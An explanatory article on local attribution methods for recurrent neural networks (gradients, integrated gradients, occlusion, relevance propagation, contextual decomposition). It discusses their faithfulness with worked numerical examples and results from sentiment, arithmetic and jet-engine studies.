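# Local explanations for recurrent neural networks: saliency, LIME and their faithfulness

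## Recurrent networks and explanations of a single decision

A recurrent neural network is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a film review, daily rainfall measurements or the card payments on a bank account. It takes in one element at a time and carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. To classify a sequence, for example as a favourable or hostile review, or as fraud or not, it computes the answer from the hidden state after the last element.

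People who depend on such a decision often want to know what in the sequence led to it. A common answer is an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each element mattered. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over the input. Attributions are easy to produce, but it is harder to tell whether they describe what the network computed, partly because a recurrent network mixes its inputs together.

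### One element at a time

Before a network can read a word, a lookup table turns the word into a vector, its embedding. Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the vectors of a sequence of length $T$, and $h_t$ the hidden state after step $t$. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) gives recurrence in one line:

$$h_t = \phi_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network applies the same function $\phi_\theta$ at every step, so one set of weights can handle a sequence of any length. The drawback is that the steps have to run in order.

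The simplest $\phi_\theta$ multiplies $h_{t-1}$ by one matrix and $x_t$ by another, adds the results and squashes each number into a fixed range. Every step rewrites the whole memory, so traces of early elements fade. During training, the error signal that corrects the weights also usually shrinks as it travels back through the steps. Recent inputs therefore get most of the credit, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, and the network tends to learn solutions that use the end of the sequence and neglect its beginning.

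Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get around this. It keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, as a separate lane for memory. At each step it makes three soft choices about that lane, which *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sums up as "what to keep, what to write, and what to reveal". The equations in their most common form are:

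$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g) && \text{candidate content}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
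\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are weights. The function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps a number to between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero.

The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old cell state elementwise, so an entry near 1 keeps the old value and an entry near 0 erases it. Small departures from 1 compound, so a forget gate of 0.9 at twenty consecutive steps shrinks a value to 12% of its original size. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content from the current element, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. Because the cell state is a sum of old and new content, content can survive for a long time if the forget gate stays close to 1. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state. The gates at the next step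 and the final readout depend on the cell state only through this hidden state.

After the last element, a linear layer turns the hidden state into a score for each class $c$:

$$f_c(\mathbf{x}) = w_c^\top h_T + b_c$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole sequence, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights for that class. The score $f_c$ is unrelated to the forget gate $f_t$, although both are written $f$ in the literature. Dividing $\exp f_c(\mathbf{x})$ by its sum over all classes gives a probability. Many text classifiers are bidirectional, meaning that a second LSTM reads the sentence backwards and the readout uses both final hidden states.

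This matters for explanation because a word can affect the score in two ways. It can add content to the cell, and it can change the gates, at its own step or later ones, which can scale up, scale down or erase content that other words supplied. In "not a good film", the word "not" may affect the score mainly by changing how much "good" contributes. Arras and Arjona-Medina's group note that the gates' designers meant them to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. That intent doesn't settle how much credit a word should get for its effect through a gate.

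### Where recurrent networks are at work

Since the late 2010s, transformers, which compare all the elements of a sequence with one another using an operation called attention, have displaced LSTMs from most language tasks, but LSTMs remain common for time series. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* describes an LSTM-based river model that powers the company's real-time global flood forecasts. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained a single-layer LSTM on 18,588 river basins. It uses a 180-day window of weather to forecast ten days of streamflow, with accuracy comparable to the best global systems. *The Complexity Router* (2026), a paper on choosing forecasting models by cost, includes an LSTM among its main baselines to reflect "the prevailing deployment reality in industry".

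The gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges the LSTM's two memory vectors into one and needs about a quarter fewer weights than an LSTM of the same size. It does well on event sequences, which are records such as card payments or hospital measurements that arrive at irregular times and mix numbers with categories. In *EBES*, Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues (2024) tuned nine models on ten datasets and retrained each model twenty times. The top three by average rank were all built on GRUs, ahead of a transformer, but the margins were thin. In predicting deaths from the MIMIC-III hospital records, the plain GRU scored 0.901 and the transformer 0.894, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The transformer did better on spoken Arabic digits, which form a regular time series.

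Recurrence has also returned to language modelling, by way of state-space models. The best-known is Mamba, whose update *Sessa* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The vector $y_t$ is the layer's output at step $t$, and the layer computes the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input. These matrices work similarly to the LSTM's gates, in that $A_t$ controls what stays in memory, $B_t$ controls what enters it and $C_t$ controls what is read out. Unlike the gates, they don't depend on $h_{t-1}$, so the hardware can process many steps in parallel during training.

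These models are attractive because their memory has a fixed size, whereas a transformer's store of past elements grows with the text. In *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a review of these models, Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite Jamba-1.5, a 2024 hybrid that needs 9 gigabytes for this store at a context of 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 80 for a similar transformer. They also find that attention keeps an advantage when a task depends on retrieving an exact item from earlier in the text, and hybrids that use both approaches are the usual compromise. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a language model with 550 billion parameters, combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers and accepts a million tokens. Methods that explain LSTMs are therefore still of interest, and researchers have already adapted one of them, relevance propagation, to Mamba.

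### Four meanings of "this word mattered"

Formally, an attribution method is a function. It takes a network $f$, an input $\mathbf{x}$ and a target class $c$, and returns one number per element:

$$(f, \mathbf{x}, c) \mapsto (R_1, \dots, R_T)$$

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) give an equivalent definition in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. In their example, the text is "great food" and the target class is "positive", and a method might score "great" higher than "food". The target class need not be the one the network chose, so one can also ask which words supported a different class. Many methods score each entry of a word's embedding and then add these scores to get one for the word.

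This definition does not specify what the numbers mean. "This word mattered" has at least four readings, which a toy example can distinguish. Suppose a scorer adds 2 points for each word of praise in a review but caps the total at 3. For the review "gripping, beautiful", it returns 3. The score is $\min(3,\, 2a + 2b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the respective word is present and 0 otherwise. How much did "gripping" matter?

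One reading is sensitivity, or how fast the score changes when the input changes very slightly. The derivative of the score measures this. The two words together add 4 points, well past the cap, so a slight change to either doesn't change the score, and "gripping" gets 0. For a network, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compute the squared length of the gradient, $\|\nabla_{x_t} f_c(\mathbf{x})\|^2$. Squaring discards the sign, so this version doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the class.

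Another reading treats the score as a sum to be shared out. The shares should then satisfy completeness,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\bar{\mathbf{x}}),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is a baseline input, a stand-in for "nothing there" such as a row of zero vectors. The toy scorer gives an empty review 0 points, so there are 3 to divide, and since the two words play identical parts each gets 1.5.

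Another way to score a word is to remove it and measure how much the output drops. The score is $f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus t})$, where $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus t}$ is the sequence with element $t$ replaced by a zero vector. Without "gripping", the review drops from 3 points to 2, so the word's score is 1. "Beautiful" also has a score of 1, so the two scores add up to only 2 of the review's 3 points.

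The last reading comes from a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network. One runs the network on many versions of the input with words removed, fits the surrogate to the results, and takes the weight it gives each word. With the toy scorer, the non-empty versions are "gripping" alone (2 points), "beautiful" alone (2) and both together (3). The weighted sum that best fits these three scores by least squares, with no constant term, gives each word a weight of 5/3, or about 1.67.

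The same word in the same review therefore scores 0, 1.5, 1 or 1.67, and all four scores are computed correctly. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. This is mathematically right, but a user's purpose often limits the choice. Someone who wants to know whether a review would still pass as favourable without the word "gripping" needs the effect of removing the word, which a sensitivity of 0 does not measure.

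### Faithful and plausible

An attribution can also misdescribe the computation it is meant to explain. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping two terms from earlier work, faithfulness and plausibility, strictly separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and the danger lies in one that is plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the program's actual reasons.

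The words that an explanation method marks as evidence for a classifier's decision can differ from the words that a person marks as relevant. Poerner and colleagues worked with a well-known collection of messages from twenty internet newsgroups. The name "Kolstad" appears in it 13 times, and 11 of those appearances are in posts to the electronics group. The name is therefore useful to a classifier that has to guess the group, since guessing electronics would be right for 85% of its appearances, while a blind guess among the twenty groups would be right about 5% of the time. One of the posts is a reply by a Joel Kolstad in a thread on whether radio frequencies can measure distance. When the researchers applied relevance propagation to a classifier's decision on this post, the method marked "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator had not marked the name as relevant.

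The method's choice there was an error by the standard of plausibility but may well have been faithful, because the annotator marked what makes a post about electronics, not what the classifier had picked up. The example does not prove this, since Poerner and colleagues infer from the word counts only that the classifier had "probably" learned the name. The network was also convolutional, which means it scans short windows of text, rather than recurrent. But the same reasoning applies to any classifier trained on the same posts, and it explains why agreement with human annotation is a poor test of an attribution.

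Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They extend this rule to experiments that measure whether explanations help people work with a model. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model decided.

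That leaves indirect tests, each of which relies on an assumption. A common one removes the highest-scoring elements and checks whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to what they call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. The capped scorer violates this assumption, since what "gripping" adds depends on whether "beautiful" is present, and an LSTM's gates violate it constantly. Jacovi and Goldberg expected any method to fall short of perfect faithfulness somewhere, so they called for a graded measure of whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task, region of inputs or even single input. Six years later, there is no agreed scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such measurements, reports that the available tests rest on different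 assumptions, that their results can vary with the task and the model, and that faithfulness is still "an open validation problem".

Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only one decision on one input. A general account of a network would let one predict what the network will do with inputs it has not yet seen. A high score for "Kolstad" in the post about radio frequencies does not imply that the name would cause a post about motorcycles to be assigned to the electronics group, or that the classifier treats other frequent posters' names the same way. Those are claims about a general rule, and a single attribution is compatible with many rules. Attributions for thousands of posts could suggest a rule, but someone would still have to state it and test it on new posts.

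## Film reviews: scoring words by gradients and by removal

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Human annotators rated each sentence and each phrase inside it on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained a bidirectional LSTM on these ratings and made heatmaps of its decisions. They released the network, and in 2019 Arras and colleagues used it to compare attribution methods.

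The network is small, with 60 numbers for each word and 60 in the hidden state. On whole sentences, it picks the correct class out of five 46.3% of the time and distinguishes favourable reviews from hostile ones 82.9% of the time. This accuracy is poor by current standards, but the many mistakes are useful to study because a faithful attribution has to describe a network's mistakes as well as its successes.

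### Four ways to score a word

Gradient methods start from the partial derivatives of the class score $f_c$, one for each entry of each word's vector. The gradient norm, $\|\nabla_{x_t} f_c(\mathbf{x})\|^2$, is the sensitivity score from the previous section. One forward pass computes the class score, and one backward pass computes the derivatives for all the words.

Gradient times input has the same cost. It multiplies each derivative by the value of the entry and adds up the products:

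$$R_t = \left(\nabla_{x_t} f_c(\mathbf{x})\right)^\top x_t$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a rate into an amount. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. Suppose capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment supplied 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, and gradient times input gives exactly that figure because the formula is linear. In a network, the method assumes that the slope at the actual input holds all the way back to zero.

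Integrated gradients drops that assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ to the actual input:

$$R_t = (x_t - \bar{x}_t)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f_c\big(\bar{\mathbf{x}} + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}})\big)\, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from basic calculus. The scores for all the words add up to the integral of the output's rate of change along the line, which equals the output at one end minus the output at the other. In practice, a sum over $m$ points approximates the integral, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was so nonlinear.

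Occlusion is the removal score from the previous section, $f_c(\mathbf{x}) - f_c(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus t})$. A variant uses the probability of the class instead of its score. Both require running the network once on the full sentence and once more for each word, which is 21 forward passes for a sentence of 20 words. Occlusion therefore often takes less compute than integrated gradients on a single sentence, but much more on a long document.

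### Three steps by hand

A recurrent network with one hidden unit is small enough to check by hand. Let $h_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$ with $h_0 = 0$. For the inputs 1, 0 and 0.5, the hidden states are 0.762, 0.363 and 0.593, and the last is the output. A baseline input of all zeros gives an output of 0, so the difference to explain is 0.593.

| Method | Step 1 (input 1) | Step 2 (input 0) | Step 3 (input 0.5) | Sum |
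|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.282 | 0.649 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 0.059 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.38 |
| Occlusion | 0.131 | 0 | 0.413 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.162 | 0 | 0.431 | 0.59 |

The first row shows the derivatives before squaring, which would not change their order. The plain gradient ranks the empty second step well above the first, although the second step supplied nothing and the first supplied the largest input. The chain rule shows why:

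$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = 0.420 \times 0.5 \times 0.868 \times 0.5 \times 0.649 = 0.059$$

The factor 0.420 is the slope of $\tanh$ at 1, where the curve has started to flatten. Each later step multiplies the derivative by 0.5 and by another slope below 1, which is also why gradients fade over long sequences. The score of 0.282 for the empty step is correct as a sensitivity, since raising that input by 0.01 would raise the output by about 0.003, but it has little to do with what produced the output of 0.593.

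Gradient times input ranks the empty step last, but its scores are too small because it applies the slope at the actual input, where the curve has flattened, to the whole distance from the baseline. The derivative for the first input falls from 0.25 at the baseline to 0.059 at the actual input. Its average along the line is 0.162, which is the integrated-gradients score. Only the integrated-gradients scores add up to the output. The occlusion scores also fall short of it, because occlusion removes one input at a time and the remaining input keeps the output high.

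The zeros for step 2 depend on the choice of baseline. If removed inputs were replaced by 0.5 instead of 0, occlusion would give the second step a score of −0.100, since an input of 0 keeps the output lower than an input of 0.5 would. The choice is harder with text because no real word has a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues concede this, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the natural limit for an unimportant word. Sarpong and Commey list the average input and samples from the training data among the common alternatives. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left integrated gradients out of a comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, partly because a user who doesn't already know the right attribution has no way to tune such choices.

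Li and colleagues' heatmaps showed an error similar to the empty-step error. Besides the LSTMs, they trained a simple recurrent network without gates and gave it the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradient scores put all the emphasis on the second clause and none on "I hate the movie". Yet the network rated the sentence very negative and confidently rated "though the plot is interesting" positive on its own, so the clause with almost no gradient must have determined the rating. Li and colleagues rightly concluded that first derivatives are only a rough guide to contributions in a strongly nonlinear network.

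### Deleting words from 1,849 sentences

No one can work out the right scores for a real review by hand, so Arras and colleagues used a deletion test. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and ranked the words in each by their scores for the sentence's true class. Then they deleted one, two or three words, closed the gap, and ran the network again. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the highest-scoring words first, so accuracy should drop quickly if the ranking is good. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which should raise accuracy by removing the words that led to the error.

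To get one number per method, they placed the average change in accuracy, $\Delta$, on a scale where random removal is 0 and probability-based occlusion is 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

| Ranking by | Highest first, correct sentences | Lowest first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
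| Gradient norm | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

Occlusion has an advantage here because it is nearly the same operation as the test. It scores a word by blanking it and measuring the drop in the true class's probability, and the test then cuts words and checks whether the class changes. (Arras and colleagues also ran the test by blanking words, with similar results.) When the test removes only one word, hardly any ranking could beat occlusion's. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this and use occlusion as the brute-force reference. The 35 and 66 therefore measure how well a gradient, which takes little computation, predicts the effect of removing a word. This is narrower than faithfulness, and the gaps left in a sentence may themselves disrupt the network's prediction. Relevance propagation and contextual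 decomposition scored 97 and 92 on the correct sentences without removing any words, which is more impressive than occlusion's result.

The two versions of occlusion differ because a decision depends on the scores of all five classes. Suppose a word adds 1 to the score for "positive" and 2 to the score for "very positive". The class-score version counts the word as evidence for "positive", even though the word can make "positive" less probable. The difference matters most in misclassified sentences, where the class-score version does only half as well as the other.

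Occlusion's advantage also shrinks as more words are removed. If the cap on the previous section's scorer is lowered to 2, one word of praise is enough to reach it. Removing either "gripping" or "beautiful" then changes nothing, so occlusion gives both words a score of 0, although removing both takes the output from 2 to 0. Ancona and colleagues tested this by removing random sets of features and comparing the change in the output with the sum of the features' scores. Occlusion is exact for single features by construction, but the correlation between its summed scores and the true change fell steadily as the sets grew. This happened in every experiment they ran, including one with an LSTM on film reviews. Integrated gradients is exact when all the features are removed. They also proved that none of the methods can be exact for every set size unless the model behaves linearly, in which case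 all the methods agree. Removing three words out of ten or more is close to the single-word end of this range, where occlusion is exact.

### The same kind of test in 2026

Recent work supports this, though mostly on other architectures. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, from November 2026, tested attributions for a language model with 0.8 billion parameters on 100 examples. In one task, the model judged how two sentences relate. Deleting the words that occlusion ranked highest lowered the log-odds of the model's choice by 4.1, compared with 4.7 to 4.9 for the words ranked highest by LIME and two Shapley-based methods, which try many combinations of words.

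For LSTMs, the best recent evidence comes from simulated jet engines. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs on sensor readings to predict how many more flight cycles an engine would last. They then set the highest-scoring 20% of readings to zero, which represents the average reading in their data. On the simplest dataset, this moved the forecast by about 36 cycles with integrated gradients and 35 with occlusion. On two datasets with six operating conditions, occlusion moved the forecast further than integrated gradients did, by 61 cycles compared with 42 on one and 52 compared with 35 on the other. Each of those two results comes from one network and 20 engines, and this test favours occlusion for the same reason as the film-review test does.

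Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the LSTM from a different random start. The rank correlation between the old and new attributions was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The methods may not be at fault, since two networks can reach similar forecasts in different ways. But a maintenance engineer who reads such a heatmap learns about one trained network, and should be cautious in drawing conclusions about the engine.

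Integrated gradients needs more passes through the model than gradient times input and usually scores better, but not always. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared the two on film reviews with transformers from the BERT family, using a score based on inserting and deleting words. Integrated gradients did better in three of four settings, for example scoring 0.272 against 0.238 on short reviews. With the largest model and long reviews, it did worse, scoring 0.162 against 0.195.

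In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attribution methods on two language models, Llama and Mistral, by blanking words at random with probabilities set by the attribution scores. An earlier version of this test let some methods keep far more words than others. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and the gradient methods about 20, so random scores beat the gradient methods. Huang and Chan made the expected number of kept words equal across methods.

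With the correction, the gradient methods beat random scores on only one of two tests using sentences from the Stanford treebank. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients all preserved the models' output better than random scores did when the test kept the high-scoring words. But removing the words that scored high at random disturbed both models more than removing those picked by any of the three methods. Huang and Chan leave open whether the attributions put the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context. A 2019 result on a small LSTM clearly doesn't show that gradient scores are reliable on a modern language model.

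### Evidence for and against a class

The gradient norm's result of −18 on misclassified sentences means that removing its lowest-ranked words corrected fewer decisions than removing words at random. Because squaring discards the sign, the lowest-ranked words are those with scores near zero, such as "the" and "of". Words that count strongly against the true class rank near the top, along with those that count strongly for it.

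Neither taking the square root nor keeping the sign of each derivative would help, because whether an entry of a word's vector counts for or against the class depends on both the entry's sign and the derivative's. For example, an entry of −1 with a derivative of −0.8 contributes about +0.8 to the score. Gradient times input keeps both signs, which explains much of its lead over the gradient norm, particularly the 31 against −18.

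Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) show the effect with the same network in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They scored every word in the 2,210 test sentences for the class "very positive". The ten highest by squared gradient included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". In the heatmaps for very negative reviews, "thrilling" and "must-see" sometimes got high scores too. These scores are valid as measures of the network's sensitivity to each word, but a reader who takes a dark patch on the heatmap as a reason for the verdict will mistake words that count against it for words that support it.

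Occlusion does produce signed scores. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used them in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* to find words that misled a bidirectional LSTM on the same treebank, which were those whose removal made the correct label more likely. The top-ranked word was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". Others were "bonehead", in praise of "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and "enjoying", in a reviewer's complaint that "i should be enjoying this". Each word usually signals one sentiment, but the rest of the sentence cancels or reverses it.

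### "Never" and "fails"

The sentence "it never fails to engage us" poses the same problem. Annotators rated it very positive, but the released network classified it as negative. Arras and colleagues examined this error in 2019 using heatmaps from relevance propagation, which gives signed scores and had done well in their tests. The heatmap marked "fails" as evidence for the negative classification but did not show that "never" reversed its meaning.

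They then wrote shorter versions of the sentence. The network rated "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative, so it could handle "never" before a positive phrase. But it rated both "fails to engage us" and "never fails to engage us" negative. Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the negation. That fits the ratings, but they did not test it inside the network.

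A second mistake showed that the choice of negating word also matters. The network gave a very positive rating to a review that removed a film from the reader's "must-see list". It rated "neither a must-see film" as negative, but still rated "never a must-see film" as very positive.

The most informative result comes from phrases that Arras and colleagues generated in bulk, since a handful of sentences can't establish how a network treats negation in general. They paired negations with words that the network rated strongly positive or negative. The network classified 60% of the pairs with a positive word as negative, so it often accounted for the negation there. Of the pairs with a negative word, it classified 81% as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. Its trouble with "never fails" was therefore part of a much wider failure to account for the negation of negative words.

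Li and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry when they plotted the network's internal vectors, where "not bad" lay nearer to negative words than to positive ones. They took this as a sign that the network had learned that "not bad" is weaker praise than "good". Arras and colleagues concluded that the network mostly failed to detect the negation. The bulk test favours Arras and colleagues' reading, because a network that had learned the distinction should have moved far more than 1% of the pairs out of the negative classes.

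## Adding and subtracting: passing relevance back through gates

The correct attribution is known for arithmetic, unlike for film reviews. If a network reads a sequence and returns 0.7 + 0.9, the two numbers contributed 0.7 and 0.9, and the rest of the sequence contributed nothing. In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers and checked whether attribution methods could recover each number's contribution.

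Each element of a sequence is a vector with two slots. Most elements are distractors, with a random number in one slot and a zero in the other. At positions $a$ and $b$, the numbers $n_a$ and $n_b$ are in the other slot, and the network has to output $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$. The task usually includes separate markers for the two numbers, but Arras and colleagues left them out because it isn't clear what score a marker should get.

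Each network has one memory cell and 17 weights. Arras and colleagues trained them on sequences of 4 to 10 elements and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. For each task they kept 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001, so a wrong attribution is very unlikely to come from a mistake in the network's arithmetic.

### Relevance that travels backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation did best in this test. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for networks without recurrence. It takes the class score $f_c(\mathbf{x})$ as the relevance of the output, then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, layer by layer, back to the inputs.

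In a linear layer, the value of unit $j$ is a sum, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. The epsilon rule gives each lower unit a share in proportion to its term in that sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Suppose a unit's value of 2 is the sum of two terms, 3 and −1, and its relevance is 4. The lower units that contributed these terms then get relevance of 6 and −2. The small positive number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the shares when the terms nearly cancel, as 3 and −2.99 do. A function such as $\tanh$ has only one input, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

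Conservation means that each step passes down as much relevance as it receives, so the input scores add up to $f_c(\mathbf{x})$. In practice, the constants $b_j$ absorb some relevance because they have no units below them, and $\epsilon$ absorbs a little more.

The three-step network from the previous section, $h_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$, has no gates, so these rules are enough to explain it. For the inputs 1, 0 and 0.5, it outputs 0.593. The sum inside the last tanh has 0.5 from the input and 0.182 from the previous hidden state, so the input gets 0.435 of the 0.593 and the other 0.158 goes back to step 2. The input at step 2 was 0, so all of the 0.158 goes to step 1.

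Relevance propagation's scores of 0.158, 0 and 0.435 are close to the 0.162, 0 and 0.431 from integrated gradients, but required only one backward pass. Gradient times input gave the first input just 0.059. It multiplies by the slope of $\tanh$, which is 0.42 at an input of 1, whereas relevance propagation in effect multiplies by the ratio of output to input, which is 0.76 there and is much less affected by saturation.

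### Dividing a product

An LSTM also multiplies a signal $z_s$ by a gate $z_g$, giving $z_p = z_g z_s$. The signal may be the new content or the stored cell state. The epsilon rule does not apply to a product, which has no separate terms, so Arras and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the product's relevance $R_p$ between the gate and the signal.

Signal-takes-all, which Arras and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The proportional rule, which Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues proposed the same year for machine translation, gives the gate $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ and the signal $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R_p$. The absolute rule uses the same fractions with $|z_g|$ and $|z_s|$, and the last rule gives half of $R_p$ to each.

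For example, suppose a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of −0.8, and the relevance of the product is its value, −0.72.

| Rule | Gate gets | Signal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-takes-all | 0 | −0.72 |
| Proportional | −6.48 | +5.76 |
| Absolute | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Half each | −0.36 | −0.36 |

All four rules conserve relevance, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. The proportional rule fails here because it treats the factors of a product like terms of a sum. Since 0.9 and −0.8 almost cancel when added, the rule produces huge shares and reverses the sign of the signal's share.

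A gate passes any relevance it receives back to the current element and the previous hidden state, because the network computes the gate from them. In the arithmetic task, every distractor feeds into the gates at its own step. A rule that assigns relevance to gates can therefore give some to numbers that had no effect on the answer.

The original argument for signal-takes-all was that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. If a gate is nearly closed, little of the signal reaches later layers, so little relevance comes back to be passed on. Arras and colleagues added a mathematical argument in a 2019 chapter written with Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's designers. They find the nearest point where the product would be zero and assign relevance to whatever has to change to reach it. A sigmoid gate can come close to zero but never reach it, so only the signal has to change.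 The argument is exact if the signal is linear and approximate if it passes through $\tanh$.

For a simplified LSTM, in which new content depends only on the current element, the rule gives a simple formula. The relevance that step $t$ gets from one memory cell is

$$R_t = c\, \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, i_t\, g_t ,$$

where $c$ is the same for every step. This is the content that the step wrote to the cell, multiplied by the fraction that the later forget gates let through. It seems a sensible description of where the final content came from. But it gives an element no credit for opening or closing a gate.

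### Dividing the hidden state

Two other methods split up the hidden state as the network computes it. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, proposed contextual decomposition, which scores a chosen word or phrase. It runs the LSTM forwards while keeping two accounts, one for the chosen words and one for everything else, so that the final hidden state is

$$h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T .$$

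The score of the chosen words for class $c$ is $w_c^\top \beta_T$. Scoring every word in a sentence takes one run per word.

Because $\tanh(u+v)$ is not $\tanh u + \tanh v$, the method averages each part's contribution over the order in which the parts are added. If $u$ and $v$ are both 1, whichever comes first adds 0.762 and the other adds 0.202, so each gets the average, 0.482. The method treats the sigmoid in the gates similarly. When a gate multiplies the two accounts together, the method assigns the product to $\gamma$. As a result, if "not" works by changing what happens to "good", that effect is missing from the scores of both words. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method to measure how much words depend on each other, counts this omission as a separate source of error.

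Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, proposed the recurrent attribution method, or REAT. It assumes that the hidden state follows $h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction kept from the previous step and $\tilde h_t$ is what the current step adds. The score is then

$$R_t = w_c^\top\big(\alpha_T \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot \tilde h_t\big).$$

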